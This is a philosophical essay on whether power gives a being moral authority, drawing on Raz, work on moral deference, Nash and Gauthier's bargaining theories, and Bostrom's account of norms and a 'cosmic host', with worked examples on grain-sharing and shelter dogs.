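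Goodness may not be enough either. A saintly neighbour can't make it obligatory for you to take up the cello by telling you to. Adams thought that obligations arise within relationships, in which one person can reasonably demand something of another. On his view, God's relationship to people is part of what gives the commands their force. That may explain why God has an authority the neighbour lacks, but it doesn't make power the explanation. (Bargaining theories of morality, and Nick Bostrom's idea of a "cosmic host" of powerful beings whose preferences might shape moral norms, give power a different role.)

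### From power to moral knowledge

Someone who gives up on the argument from command might still think that a very powerful being is worth listening to:

1. A very powerful being probably knows a great deal.
2. A being that knows a great deal is probably reliable about morality.
3. People have moral reason to follow reliable moral judgments.

So people have moral reason to follow the judgments of a very powerful being.

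Whether the first step holds depends on how the being became powerful. A storm is powerful but knows nothing, and a king may inherit an army he doesn't know how to lead. A being that gained its power by outwitting rivals for a thousand years must know a lot about getting what it wants, and probably a lot about its rivals. But it may know nothing about grief or friendship, unless knowing about them was useful to it.

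The second step is partly right, because many moral disagreements are about facts. People who disagree about whether fishing is cruel may disagree only about whether a trout feels pain. A being that could settle this would greatly improve their moral judgments. But Kagan and a unitarian would still disagree about the man and the mouse with equally painful burns, even if the being told them exactly how much each burn hurt. Knowing all the facts about the burns doesn't obviously settle whether the man's pain matters more.

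The being might also be able to work out moral truths yet have no interest in acting on them. Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an artificial agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he meant skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. A fraudster who improves at these things usually gets better at fraud. If intelligence is only this kind of skill, nothing in it seems to make a being care about others.

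Kant and many philosophers since have thought that reason does constrain goals. On their view, a fully rational being would see that other people's ends matter and would be moved by this. Bostrom's thesis is compatible with that view, because a being could be extremely good at planning without being fully rational in this sense. A Kantian can therefore trust a perfectly rational being, but she can't infer from a being's power that it is perfectly rational. Power is evidence of skill at getting things done, and both sides can agree that this skill might serve bad goals.

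The being's motives matter even to someone who wants only its opinion. Suppose it knows that a war would be unjust but would profit from it. Its knowledge doesn't make its public statements more reliable, and may make its lies more convincing. The same worry came up with Agar's post-persons, who would benefit if ordinary people believed that post-persons had a higher status. The third step of the argument is about reliable judgments, but other people can only go by what the being tells them.

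People could check the being's record of moral advice. If they had often rejected its advice at first and later accepted it for reasons they understood, they would have some evidence that it was reliable. This evidence would be weaker if the being could manipulate what they came to accept. The evidence would also come from the advice rather than the being's power, so people could gather the same kind of evidence about someone with no power at all.

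### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz makes the third step more precise in *The Problem of Authority*, where he asks how anyone could be justified in demanding that we subject our will to theirs. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that someone normally has authority over us if we are likely to act better on the reasons we already have by accepting their directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

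Suppose a volunteer at an animal shelter wants to treat whichever of two dogs is in more pain. She chooses correctly 60% of the time, because she goes by whimpering, while the vet is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 42 of every 100 pairs of dogs, and the vet will be right about 36 of those. The volunteer already has a reason to help the dog in more pain, and she will succeed more often if she does as the vet says.

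Raz also thinks that a binding directive replaces some of the volunteer's own reasons rather than being weighed against them. The vet has already taken the whimpering into account, so the volunteer would count it twice if she also treated it as a reason against the vet's instructions. If she followed her own opinion whenever they disagreed, she would again be right only 60% of the time. Critics object that it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case. Raz's main reply is that people should make exceptions only when the directive is clearly mistaken, as it would be if the volunteer found that one of the dogs had died.

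Authority of this kind extends only to some matters and some people. The vet has it over how the volunteer treats the dogs but not over whom the volunteer marries, and the vet may have none over a visiting vet who is just as good. Raz's independence condition also requires that acting on the right reasons matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself. In the Stanford entry's example, government psychologists could direct Alf to better friendships than he would choose himself, but it would still be better for him to choose his own.

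### A powerful being that does not care

A being with enormous power and knowledge might not care about anyone's welfare. If it orders people to cover their farmland with mirrors because it likes the glitter, obeying does not help them act better on their own reasons. Under Raz's thesis, the order therefore has no authority, however powerful the being is.

But the being's indifference doesn't always rule out authority. Suppose it wants clear sea lanes for its own cargo and publishes routes for every ship. Captains who follow the routes have far fewer collisions. They have strong reasons to keep their crews alive, and following the routes helps them act on those reasons, so under the thesis the being seems to have authority over their routes. Raz also held that authorities should base their directives on reasons that apply to their subjects, and this being's directives match those reasons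 only by accident. Its authority would last only as long as its interests matched the captains'.

Power can matter when people need to coordinate. Suppose three villages share a river and each proposes a different timetable for watering the fields. Any fair timetable would work if everyone kept to it. If only one being is strong enough to assure each village that the others will comply, the villagers have a good reason to follow its timetable rather than an equally fair one from someone without that power. Raz considered the ability to secure coordination a major factor in the legitimacy of political authorities, and an earlier version of the Stanford entry notes that a state needs the power to compel people who do not want to cooperate. But the villagers' reason to follow the timetable comes from their need for water. If the timetable left one village without any, the being's power to enforce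 it would give that village no moral reason to accept it.

Threats are a harder case because they can give people a moral reason to obey. If the being will drown a city unless people put up the mirrors, they have an excellent reason to do so. The philosopher David Enoch discusses a dictator whose government will respond with violence if anyone disobeys his young son. The boy's orders give people a reason to comply, but Enoch thinks this isn't an exercise of authority, because the reason comes from the violence that would follow disobedience. Similarly, the people under the mirrors would be obeying to save the city, and would be free to ignore the order if they found another way to protect it.

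Another case suggests that Raz's thesis counts too many beings as authorities. In Thomas Christiano's adaptation of an example from Bernard Williams, the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. George accepts because he is so incompetent that he will slow production more than anyone else they could appoint. He acts better on his own reasons for hindering the Nazis by following their orders badly, so the thesis seems to imply that they have authority over him, which is absurd.

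One response is to add conditions. Nathan Adams, who is not the Adams of the divine command theory, thinks that an authority must also be trustworthy and must recognize the responsibility that comes with changing other people's reasons. These conditions would exclude the Nazis and probably the indifferent being with the sea routes. The captains would still be wise to follow the routes, but they would be using them as information, like a tide table, rather than obeying an authority.

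Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, makes the more basic objection that better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. A client may do much better by following her financial adviser's instructions, yet she doesn't owe it to him to invest as he says, and he has no standing to demand it. The better results may show that she should treat him as if he had authority, but not that he has it. Raz replies that someone can have the power to impose duties without having a right to obedience. He could also say that the adviser is only telling his client how to make more money, which she need not want.

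People might also be unable to tell whether a being that knew far more than they did met Raz's conditions. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, points out that Raz thinks people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. She doubts that they often can, because what the right reasons require may be too vague, and people may have no way to compare the value of acting on those reasons with the value of deciding for themselves. The volunteer can examine a dog after its operation and see whether the vet was right. But if a being told people to let a species die out for reasons nobody could follow, they might never find out whether its judgment was better than theirs. They could gamble on obeying it, but as Placani notes of such cases, acting as if an authority were legitimate is different from believing that it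 is.

### Deferring about right and wrong

Many philosophers find it troubling to defer to another being on moral questions, even if we could somehow establish that it was honest and more reliable about them than we are. It may still seem obvious that we should believe such a being, as we believe a reliable doctor.

Sarah McGrath's *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) is about people who know all the relevant nonmoral facts and rely on someone else only for the moral conclusion. Believing that eating meat is wrong just because a friend says so seems much stranger than believing that a bridge is unsafe just because an engineer says so. McGrath thinks this difference needs explaining, and that it particularly challenges moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are such facts, some people should know more of them than others, and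 it is unclear why the rest shouldn't rely on what those people tell them.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why. Someone who understands can explain the reasons in her own words and apply them to similar cases. A farmer who believes a being that tells him his cages are wrong may know that they are wrong, but he won't know whether a slightly larger cage would be acceptable until he asks again. If he opens the cages, he does so because of what the being told him, not because the hens are suffering. Hills thinks his act therefore has less moral worth than it would if he were responding to their suffering.

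Paulina Sliwa (*In Defense of Moral Testimony*, 2012) replies that people rely on moral advice all the time and that there is often nothing wrong with it. A man who is furious with his brother may know that his anger is distorting his judgment, and ask a calmer friend whether he is being unfair. He asks because he wants to do the right thing, which is to his credit. Sliwa suggests that other features of the troubling examples explain our reaction, such as the person's needing to ask about something obvious.

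Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) argues that deferring to someone with better moral judgment can reduce the risk of wronging other people. Suppose a teacher has to decide how to punish a pupil. She knows that she is unfair in three cases out of ten, while the deputy head is unfair in one. If they disagree and she follows her own judgment so that the decision reflects her own understanding, she exposes the pupil to an extra risk of injustice. The pupil could reasonably object to bearing that risk for the sake of her moral development.

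This seems right about what the teacher should do now, and Hills could agree that people who can't work out the answer in time should avoid doing wrong. The teacher can also follow the deputy's advice today and ask for his reasons tomorrow. If a person put every moral question to a being whose reasons she could never grasp, she couldn't learn from its reasons in this way, and over the years she might lose the ability to notice when its advice got worse.

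Sliwa's and Enoch's arguments support deferring to someone because they are more likely to be right. The power to dismiss the teacher would not make the deputy head's judgment about the pupil more reliable. It would only make it harder for the teacher to tell whether she was following his advice because it was good or because she feared losing her job.

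## Moral norms shaped by the powerful

Power could affect what morality requires even if it doesn't make anyone's moral judgment more reliable. Some philosophers think moral rules come from agreements, and people who can easily do without an agreement usually get better terms.

Contractarians hold that moral norms get their force from mutual agreement among mainly self-interested people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view to Hobbes and names David Gauthier as its most prominent modern defender. Contractualists such as Scanlon also appeal to agreement but ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject. On Scanlon's view, Jones has a strong complaint about being left under the equipment at the television station, even if he could never do anything for the viewers in return. A contractarian has to show that the viewers would gain by agreeing to a rule of rescue, perhaps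 because any of them might need rescuing one day.

### How a better alternative changes the deal

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the benefits of a deal. Under this rule, the parties choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains, where each party's gain is how much more it gets than it would without a deal. *Bargaining Solutions* (2026), a set of lecture notes, presents the rule as one of two popular solutions.

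Suppose Ruth and Colin can harvest 100 sacks of grain if they work together, and each sack is worth one unit of utility to whoever gets it. If both would get nothing without a deal, Nash's rule gives them 50 sacks each, because that split makes the product of their gains as large as possible (50 × 50 = 2,500). A split of 60 to 40 gives a product of only 2,400.

Now suppose Ruth has a tractor and could harvest 40 sacks alone. The rule gives her 70 sacks and Colin 30:

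- Split of 50 to 50: (50 − 40) × 50 = 500
- Split of 70 to 30: (70 − 40) × 30 = 900

Ruth gets the 40 sacks she could have had anyway, plus half of the other 60. Neither of them wants grain more than before. If Ruth wanted every sack twice as much, every product would double, so the same split would still have the largest product. Under this rule, a better alternative strengthens a person's claim, but a stronger preference in this sense does not.

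Need can even reduce a person's share. Suppose neither has a tractor, but Colin is so hungry that the first few sacks matter far more to him than later ones, and his utility is the square root of the number he gets. The rule then gives Ruth about 67 sacks and Colin about 33. Ruth gets more because Colin would rather settle for a small share than risk getting nothing.

A threat can get Ruth the same 70 sacks as the tractor did. If she has no tractor but will burn down Colin's barn unless he makes a deal, and the fire would leave him at −40 units, a split of 70 to 30 gives each of them a gain of 70. The product of their gains is then 4,900, compared with 50 × 90 = 4,500 for an equal split.

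Kibris (2008) points out that Nash's model treats two negotiations as the same problem if they have the same possible payoffs and the same outcome without a deal. The model therefore gives the same result whether Ruth built her tractor or stole it. This is a serious fault in a theory of what bargainers owe each other, though not in a model meant to predict what they will get. Rawls objected that unrestricted bargaining would distribute goods "to each according to his threat advantage".

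### Gauthier's starting point

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to show that even people who don't care about others have reason to be moral. Cooperation benefits everyone, but each person does best by cheating while the others keep their word, and if everyone cheats, nobody benefits. Gauthier thought people would do better as "constrained maximizers", who keep fair agreements with anyone else disposed to keep them, because others could then trust them enough to cooperate.

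To settle the terms, Gauthier proposed a principle called minimax relative concession, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes. People compare what they give up with what they could have hoped for:

relative concession = (best possible share − actual share) ÷ (best possible share − share without a deal)

The parties then choose the division that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. When Ruth has the tractor, she can hope for at most all 100 sacks, and Colin for at most 60, because she won't accept less than 40. In an equal split, Ruth concedes 50 of the 60 sacks at stake for her, a relative concession of 0.83, while Colin concedes 10 of his 60, or 0.17. At 70 to 30 they both concede exactly half, so Gauthier's principle gives the same division as Nash's rule here.

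In 2013 Gauthier stopped treating morality as a bargaining problem. He instead described rational people as cooperators who don't let possible benefits go to waste. He proposed maximizing the smallest proportionate gain, where a person's proportionate gain is the fraction of her possible gain that she gets. This still gives Ruth 70 sacks, since she and Colin each gain 30 out of a possible 60.

Gauthier differs from Nash on where bargaining starts. Adapting an idea from Locke, he requires that people not improve their starting position by making others worse off. This rules out advantages gained by arson or by stealing a tractor, so in those cases Ruth and Colin return to an equal split. If Ruth built the tractor herself, she keeps her advantage. The condition removes the benefits of force but not those of talent or luck, and the Stanford entry notes that differences in natural ability could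 bring dominance back.

A contractarian can't defend this condition just by calling it fair, because if some things are unfair before anyone has agreed to anything, agreement is not the source of all moral norms. Gauthier's better defence is that people forced into a bargain will break it as soon as they can, so such bargains are unstable. This is a good reason for Ruth to avoid threats if Colin could take revenge while she slept, but it would not persuade a being so strong that nobody could ever take revenge on it.

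Such a being would also have less reason to become a constrained maximizer, because it could take what it wanted without earning anyone's trust. The philosopher Jean Hampton argued that even among equals, whatever makes people unable to cooperate without a contract may make them break it afterwards. Gauthier answered that people can change their dispositions and stop looking for chances to cheat, but many commentators doubt that purely self-interested people could do this.

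### People and animals with nothing to offer

Under Nash's rule, Colin's share shrinks as Ruth's alternative improves. If she could harvest 80 sacks alone, he would get 10, and if she could harvest all 100, he would get none. She would then have nothing to gain from an agreement with him, and it seems a contractarian must conclude that she owes him nothing.

Animals are almost always in this position. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, a section of his book *Theories of Justice* (1989), the political philosopher Brian Barry argues that if morality is a practice of restraint for mutual advantage, people cannot have direct duties to spare animals suffering. A dog can learn not to bite, but not as its side of a moral bargain. Barry thinks that mutual advantage explains a lot of history, including the enslavement of defeated peoples and the near-extermination of native peoples by European settlers, because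 the victors had little to gain from restraint. But he insists that this does not justify what they did.

Charles Mills and Carole Pateman also use contracts to explain oppression. Mills argues that white people have had a real, though often unspoken, agreement to maintain white supremacy, and Pateman argues that men have had a similar agreement to dominate women. Both condemn these agreements, which shows that a rule can come from an agreement among the powerful and still be wrong. Gauthier could reply that the agreements were also irrational because they excluded people who had a great deal to contribute, but this reply does not help anyone who really has nothing to contribute.

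Eggers points out in *Applied ethics A challenge to contractarianism* that modern contractarians have only a hypothetical agreement in mind, which requires no one's express consent. Animals and small children are therefore not excluded simply because they can't sign contracts. The difficulty is showing that self-interested people would agree to protect those who can neither help nor harm them.

Lawrence Becker replies that most disabled people can contribute, or could with suitable support, so everyone gains by including them. For those who can't, he proposes insurance that guarantees decent care to anyone who needs it. But if people know their own health when they bargain, the healthy have reason to reject this scheme. Suppose the care costs £20,000 a year. A healthy person with a one-in-a-hundred chance of needing it might pay £200 for cover, but someone who already needs it will cost the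 scheme the full £20,000, so the healthy would do better with a scheme that excluded that person. People might accept equal premiums if nobody knew who was healthy, but a contractarian would have to explain why self-interested people should ignore what they know.

Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers think that contracts depend on trust, and that people who rely on others for care contribute by trusting them. A society with more trust spends less on enforcing agreements. This may be true, but it makes a disabled woman's claim to care depend on whether she keeps trusting her carers. Someone who had been neglected and no longer trusted anybody would seem to need protection more.

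The philosopher Andrew Cohen has suggested that animals can gain moral standing through agreements between people. Suppose Bob will cooperate with Jane only if she accepts that she has duties to his dog, Rosko. If she agrees and then hurts Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob. Julia Tanner objects that Rosko's standing then depends on what Bob happens to care about, so a stray or a rat that nobody cares about would have none.

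This reply also requires people to bring their concern for others to the bargaining table, which Gauthier did not allow. Susan Dimock has argued that one reason to exclude this concern is that other people can exploit it. If Jane has been brought up to put her husband's happiness before her own, she may agree to do all the housework. Excluding such feelings protects Jane, but it also removes the only protection Rosko had.

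Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that contractarianism can justify equal standing for human persons in some respects and decent treatment for many animals, while allowing some beings to have more standing than others. Kagan's moral status, by contrast, depends on a being's own capacities, so two identical dogs would have the same status but could differ in standing if only one had an owner who bargained for it.

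Barry considers a different way to include animals, based on Rawls's idea of people choosing principles of justice without knowing who they would turn out to be. He sees no reason in principle why the choosers should not represent every sentient being. None could bargain from strength, because none would know whether it was a human or a flea. But Barry doubts the exercise helps much. Someone who asks what rules she would want if she were a bear learns only that bears suffer when people set dogs on them, which was already enough to condemn bear-baiting.

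Shulman and Bostrom see problems both with weighting every agent's preferences equally and with weighting them by bargaining power. Equal weights may not persuade the powerful to cooperate, because they would get no more than agents with no alternatives. Weights based on bargaining power might persuade them, but Shulman and Bostrom say that this comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'". It also gives no guidance to a rich person who wants to help the vulnerable regardless of what they could force her to give.

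### Norms as idealized praise and blame

Whereas Gauthier asked what rational people would agree to, Bostrom's draft *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022) starts from the norms that groups actually develop. People learn to predict what will make others angry, and groups gradually settle, openly or tacitly, on what to punish with gossip or exclusion. Powerful and prestigious people have more say in what the group punishes.

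On Bostrom's account, a society's moral norms are the patterns of praise and blame that would remain if people's reactions were slightly idealized. These patterns can differ somewhat from the rules people state and from how they actually react. Suppose villagers shun a woman because they think she poisoned the well. If they would stop once a test showed that the water was clean, she has not violated their norms. Bostrom compares norms to grammar, because the rules of a language are also tidier than the way people speak.

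The idealization has to be slight because people use norms to predict and influence one another. The woman can ask for a test of the water, but it would not help her much to know that her neighbours would forgive her if they became far more intelligent and thought about it for a million years.

If there are definite facts about these patterns, moral claims can be true or false, which is enough for moral realism on some definitions. Bostrom contrasts his view with forms of contractarianism that derive morality from a single deal among people with fixed interests. He describes a continuing process in which influence rises and falls, and institutions and AI systems might also take part.

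The powerful don't always get the norms that suit them. A group might adopt the rule "Help anyone in need!" when few people are in need, then meet a large and much poorer population that it could easily help. If the group's members have come to take the rule literally, they will have to do far more than they expected. A small faction can also spread a new norm by blaming people who break it, until supporting the norm is easier than resisting it.

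Conflicts between communities are harder to fit into this picture. Suppose each of two communities believes that everyone ought to favour its members. Bostrom suggests that if they have little contact, each can treat the other's word "ought" as having a different meaning. If they deal with each other often, he prefers to say that the correct view is the one that would prevail under slightly idealized conditions, and that both are wrong if neither would. It then matters whether a view would prevail because its opponents learned that they had made a mistake or because they were afraid to object. A view that prevailed through fear would still count as correct unless the idealization removed fear as well as factual error.

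### The weak and "might makes right"

Bostrom asks whether his own account comes too close to the view that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must", and he gives three answers.

Norms that protect the weak may have developed even where the powerful shaped morality. An elite faction might promise ordinary people equal treatment in return for their help against a rival, and the promise could become a norm that outlasts the rivalry. Powerful people who care about the weak can also promote protective norms, and can use their own money to help even where no norm requires it. A "higher morality", made up of the norms of some much larger community, might also require care for the badly off.

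These answers show only that the weak could be protected. If the elite never needs allies and has no kind members, the existing norms might let it treat the weak as it likes. A critic could still condemn this by appealing to higher morality, but only if the larger community has a norm against such treatment. By contrast, a unitarian or a hierarchist can say that the suffering of the weak matters whatever norms anyone has.

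Bostrom thinks that, even on his account, if people had developed the norm "Might makes right", it might still not have been permissible to treat powerless people however they liked. This is because "permissible" may be what the philosopher Saul Kripke called a rigid designator, a term that picks out the same thing in every possible situation. If English speakers had used the word "poison" for bread, they could truthfully have said "Poison is good for you", but poison would still have been deadly. Similarly, people with different norms might truthfully say "Might makes right" in their own language, even though the sentence would still be false in ours.

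This lets us condemn the strong in that other society without misusing our words. But its members could condemn us just as correctly using their words, and the point does not show that our concept is the better one to live by. The point also depends on our actual norms being decent. If the norms that fixed the meaning of "permissible" had already favoured the powerful, rigidity would preserve that bias. Bostrom seems aware that the point may not achieve much, since he wonders what difference it makes.

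### Why pleasure and pain enter the norms

Bostrom tries to explain why many people find it obvious that their own suffering is bad, without treating this as a basic moral truth. He compares a mind to a tribe and the conscious self to its village elder, who is not physically strong and can give orders only while the other members trust him. Pleasure and pain work as reinforcement, strengthening or weakening the habits that led to them. A person can put up with pain for a distant goal, but if nothing ever makes up for it, they usually give in to the pressure to change course. Selves therefore come to weigh pleasure and pain in their decisions.

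Human selves also mostly make human norms, so those norms tend to accommodate their need to avoid suffering. Animals and infants don't help make norms, but their pain can come to matter too, because some people feel compassion for them and a community may adopt a general rule that suffering counts whoever feels it. On this account, the dog's toothache matters morally because of what humans are like, and a society of philosophical Vulcans might never have developed a norm against causing pain.

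A society that values personal freedom may also leave suffering out of its norms, because free people will mostly avoid it for themselves. Other norms may spread because supporting them looks noble, even if living by them makes people miserable. Bostrom expects pressure for reform to build as the gap grows between what people feel and what their norms require.

A hedonist could accept this as psychology but object that it gets the justification backwards. On her view, people made norms against cruelty because pain is bad, and pain would be bad even without those norms. Bostrom's explanation does not refute this view, but it offers another reason why people might be so confident in it, even if it were false.

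### The cosmic host

Communities can exist inside larger ones. A family has its own norms, but it belongs to a town, and the town belongs to a country. Bostrom gives the example of a worker whose junior manager reports to a senior manager. The senior manager may never deal with the worker directly, but her wishes affect how the junior manager treats him, so the worker has reason to pay attention to them.

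At the top of the hierarchy there might be what Bostrom calls a cosmic host, the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Bostrom (2024) argues in the second draft of *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that one probably exists, because an infinite or extremely large universe would almost certainly contain very advanced civilizations. People might also be living in a computer simulation, whose makers would then belong to the host, and a god would qualify as well. Superintelligent AI that humans build could later join the host.

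The host's members might share values, ignore one another or fight. They might also be too far away to reach Earth, but Bostrom thinks they could still influence people here if they predicted how those people would act and rewarded or punished them by changing things they cared about elsewhere.

Nobody has heard from the host, but Bostrom guesses that its norms probably favour cooperation, modesty and not harming things the host cares about. He suggests that a good reason to rescue a bumblebee from your house is to cooperate with unknown powers whose relation to you may be like yours to the bee. In the 2024 draft, he argues that people should design any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen" that respects the host's norms, and should not insist that human values prevail at all costs.

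### Four reasons to defer

Bostrom gives one prudential reason and three moral reasons to respect cosmic norms. Someone could accept any of these reasons and reject the others.

The prudential reason to comply with the host is that it may be able to affect us or things we care about. This can be an excellent reason, but a shopkeeper has the same kind of reason to open her till for a looter, and that doesn't give the looter moral authority. The reason also disappears if the host can't affect us, doesn't care what we do or wants something we can't identify. A small chance of an enormous punishment doesn't help us decide what to do if the host is equally likely to punish the opposite act.

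Bostrom's constitutive ground is that cosmic norms, or an idealized version of them, may be part of what morality is. This follows naturally from his account of norms but has little appeal for anyone who rejects that account. Even people who accept the account need a reason to rank the larger community's norms above the smaller one's. If a village forbids dogfighting and the empire around it does not, the empire's size doesn't seem to make dogfighting permissible.

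Power could also shape morality directly on this ground. Bostrom allows that cosmic norms might reflect the members' preferences weighted by their resources or power. He lists several ways to divide influence, including one vote per person, one per civilization, one per joule of free energy, and more votes for more powerful civilizations. He thinks people should not pick the scheme that seems fairest to them and insist on it against the cosmic order. If the most powerful members had the most votes and wanted to torment weaker beings, we would have to ask whether their preferences could make the torment right, much as Socrates asked Euthyphro whether the gods' love makes an act pious. A defender could answer that idealization would remove such preferences, but she would have to explain why, since a preference for tormenting others need not depend on any factual mistake.

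What Bostrom calls derivative grounds don't require cosmic norms to be part of morality. They appeal to ordinary reasons for deference, which he illustrates with three cases:

- **The train:** The other passengers in a sleeping compartment all want the window open. You may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to get your way.
- **The house guest:** A visitor may have reason to follow the house rules, even if they seem odd.
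- **The immigrant:** A newcomer to a country may have reason to obey its laws, including mildly harmful ones that she could break without anyone finding out.

These reasons are convincing, but none of them comes from power. In the train case, you are the strong one, and you defer because the others' wishes matter. The case therefore supports humans deferring to weaker beings about as well as it supports deferring to the host. The guest accepted an invitation, and most immigrants chose to move, whereas humans never chose to enter the host's territory and may have as good a claim to Earth as anyone. The cases also involve small sacrifices, such as taking off your shoes when a host asks. A guest has no duty to do something cruel for her host, such as helping him beat his dog.

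The epistemic ground applies if morality doesn't depend on what anyone wants or agrees to. The host's members probably know far more than humans about almost everything else, so Bostrom asks why our species should be better at finding moral truths than the average member. But knowledge of other subjects doesn't guarantee moral knowledge, and we don't know what the host's members think. Bostrom suggests imagining how a dispute would look to a disinterested observer, or to beings that evolved differently, and keeping our options open until we know more.

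Evidence about moral truth should also come from the members' considered opinions rather than the deals they have made. Suppose two civilizations each think it wrong to destroy inhabited planets, but they sign a treaty allowing it because neither trusts the other to stop. The treaty might be a cosmic norm, but it would be no evidence that destroying inhabited planets is permissible. A norm could therefore have force on the constitutive ground even though we should reject it on the epistemic ground.

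### When a norm is only domination

The host could give humanity practical moral guidance only if five assumptions are true. Advanced beings must be rational in roughly the sense Bostrom has in mind. At least some must be able to coordinate over enormous distances, and they must have stable preferences about what happens far away. Those preferences must give us moral reasons, and we, or a superintelligence we build, must be able to find out what they are. If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%.

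Some of these chances may be lower. A message between distant stars can take thousands of years, so civilizations could hardly negotiate or check whether others kept their promises. They might try to predict one another's choices instead, but this works best between similar minds. Some advanced civilizations might prefer to hide, or have no interest in what happens elsewhere.

Even if the strongest beings impose rules, the rules may not be norms in the sense that would give others a moral reason to follow them. A norm is a standard that several agents expect one another to meet and help to maintain through restraint or mutual enforcement. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort or risk is domination. If fifty civilizations of similar strength leave young planets alone because each relies on the others to do the same, they share a norm. If one civilization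 could destroy all the others and orders them to stay away from the planets, they have a strong prudential reason to obey but no obvious moral reason to respect the order itself. They might still have a moral reason to stay away for the sake of whoever lives there.

The same distinction applies to Gauthier's bargain. While Ruth needs Colin's help, each has a reason to keep the agreement and to expect the other to keep it. Once she can harvest everything alone and has nothing to fear from him, any rule she announces about the grain is just her own decision. Contractarianism therefore explains mutual restraint best among beings of roughly equal power. Bostrom's host, like Ruth in the second case, might not need humans or have anything to fear from them.

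Weak beings can benefit from a norm they do nothing to maintain. If Bob, Jane and their neighbours expect one another not to hurt dogs, and would blame anyone who did, they share a norm that protects Rosko, even though Rosko plays no part in enforcing it. The members of a cosmic host could protect humans in the same way. Humans would then depend, as Rosko does, on stronger beings continuing to care about them or finding it useful to act as if they did.
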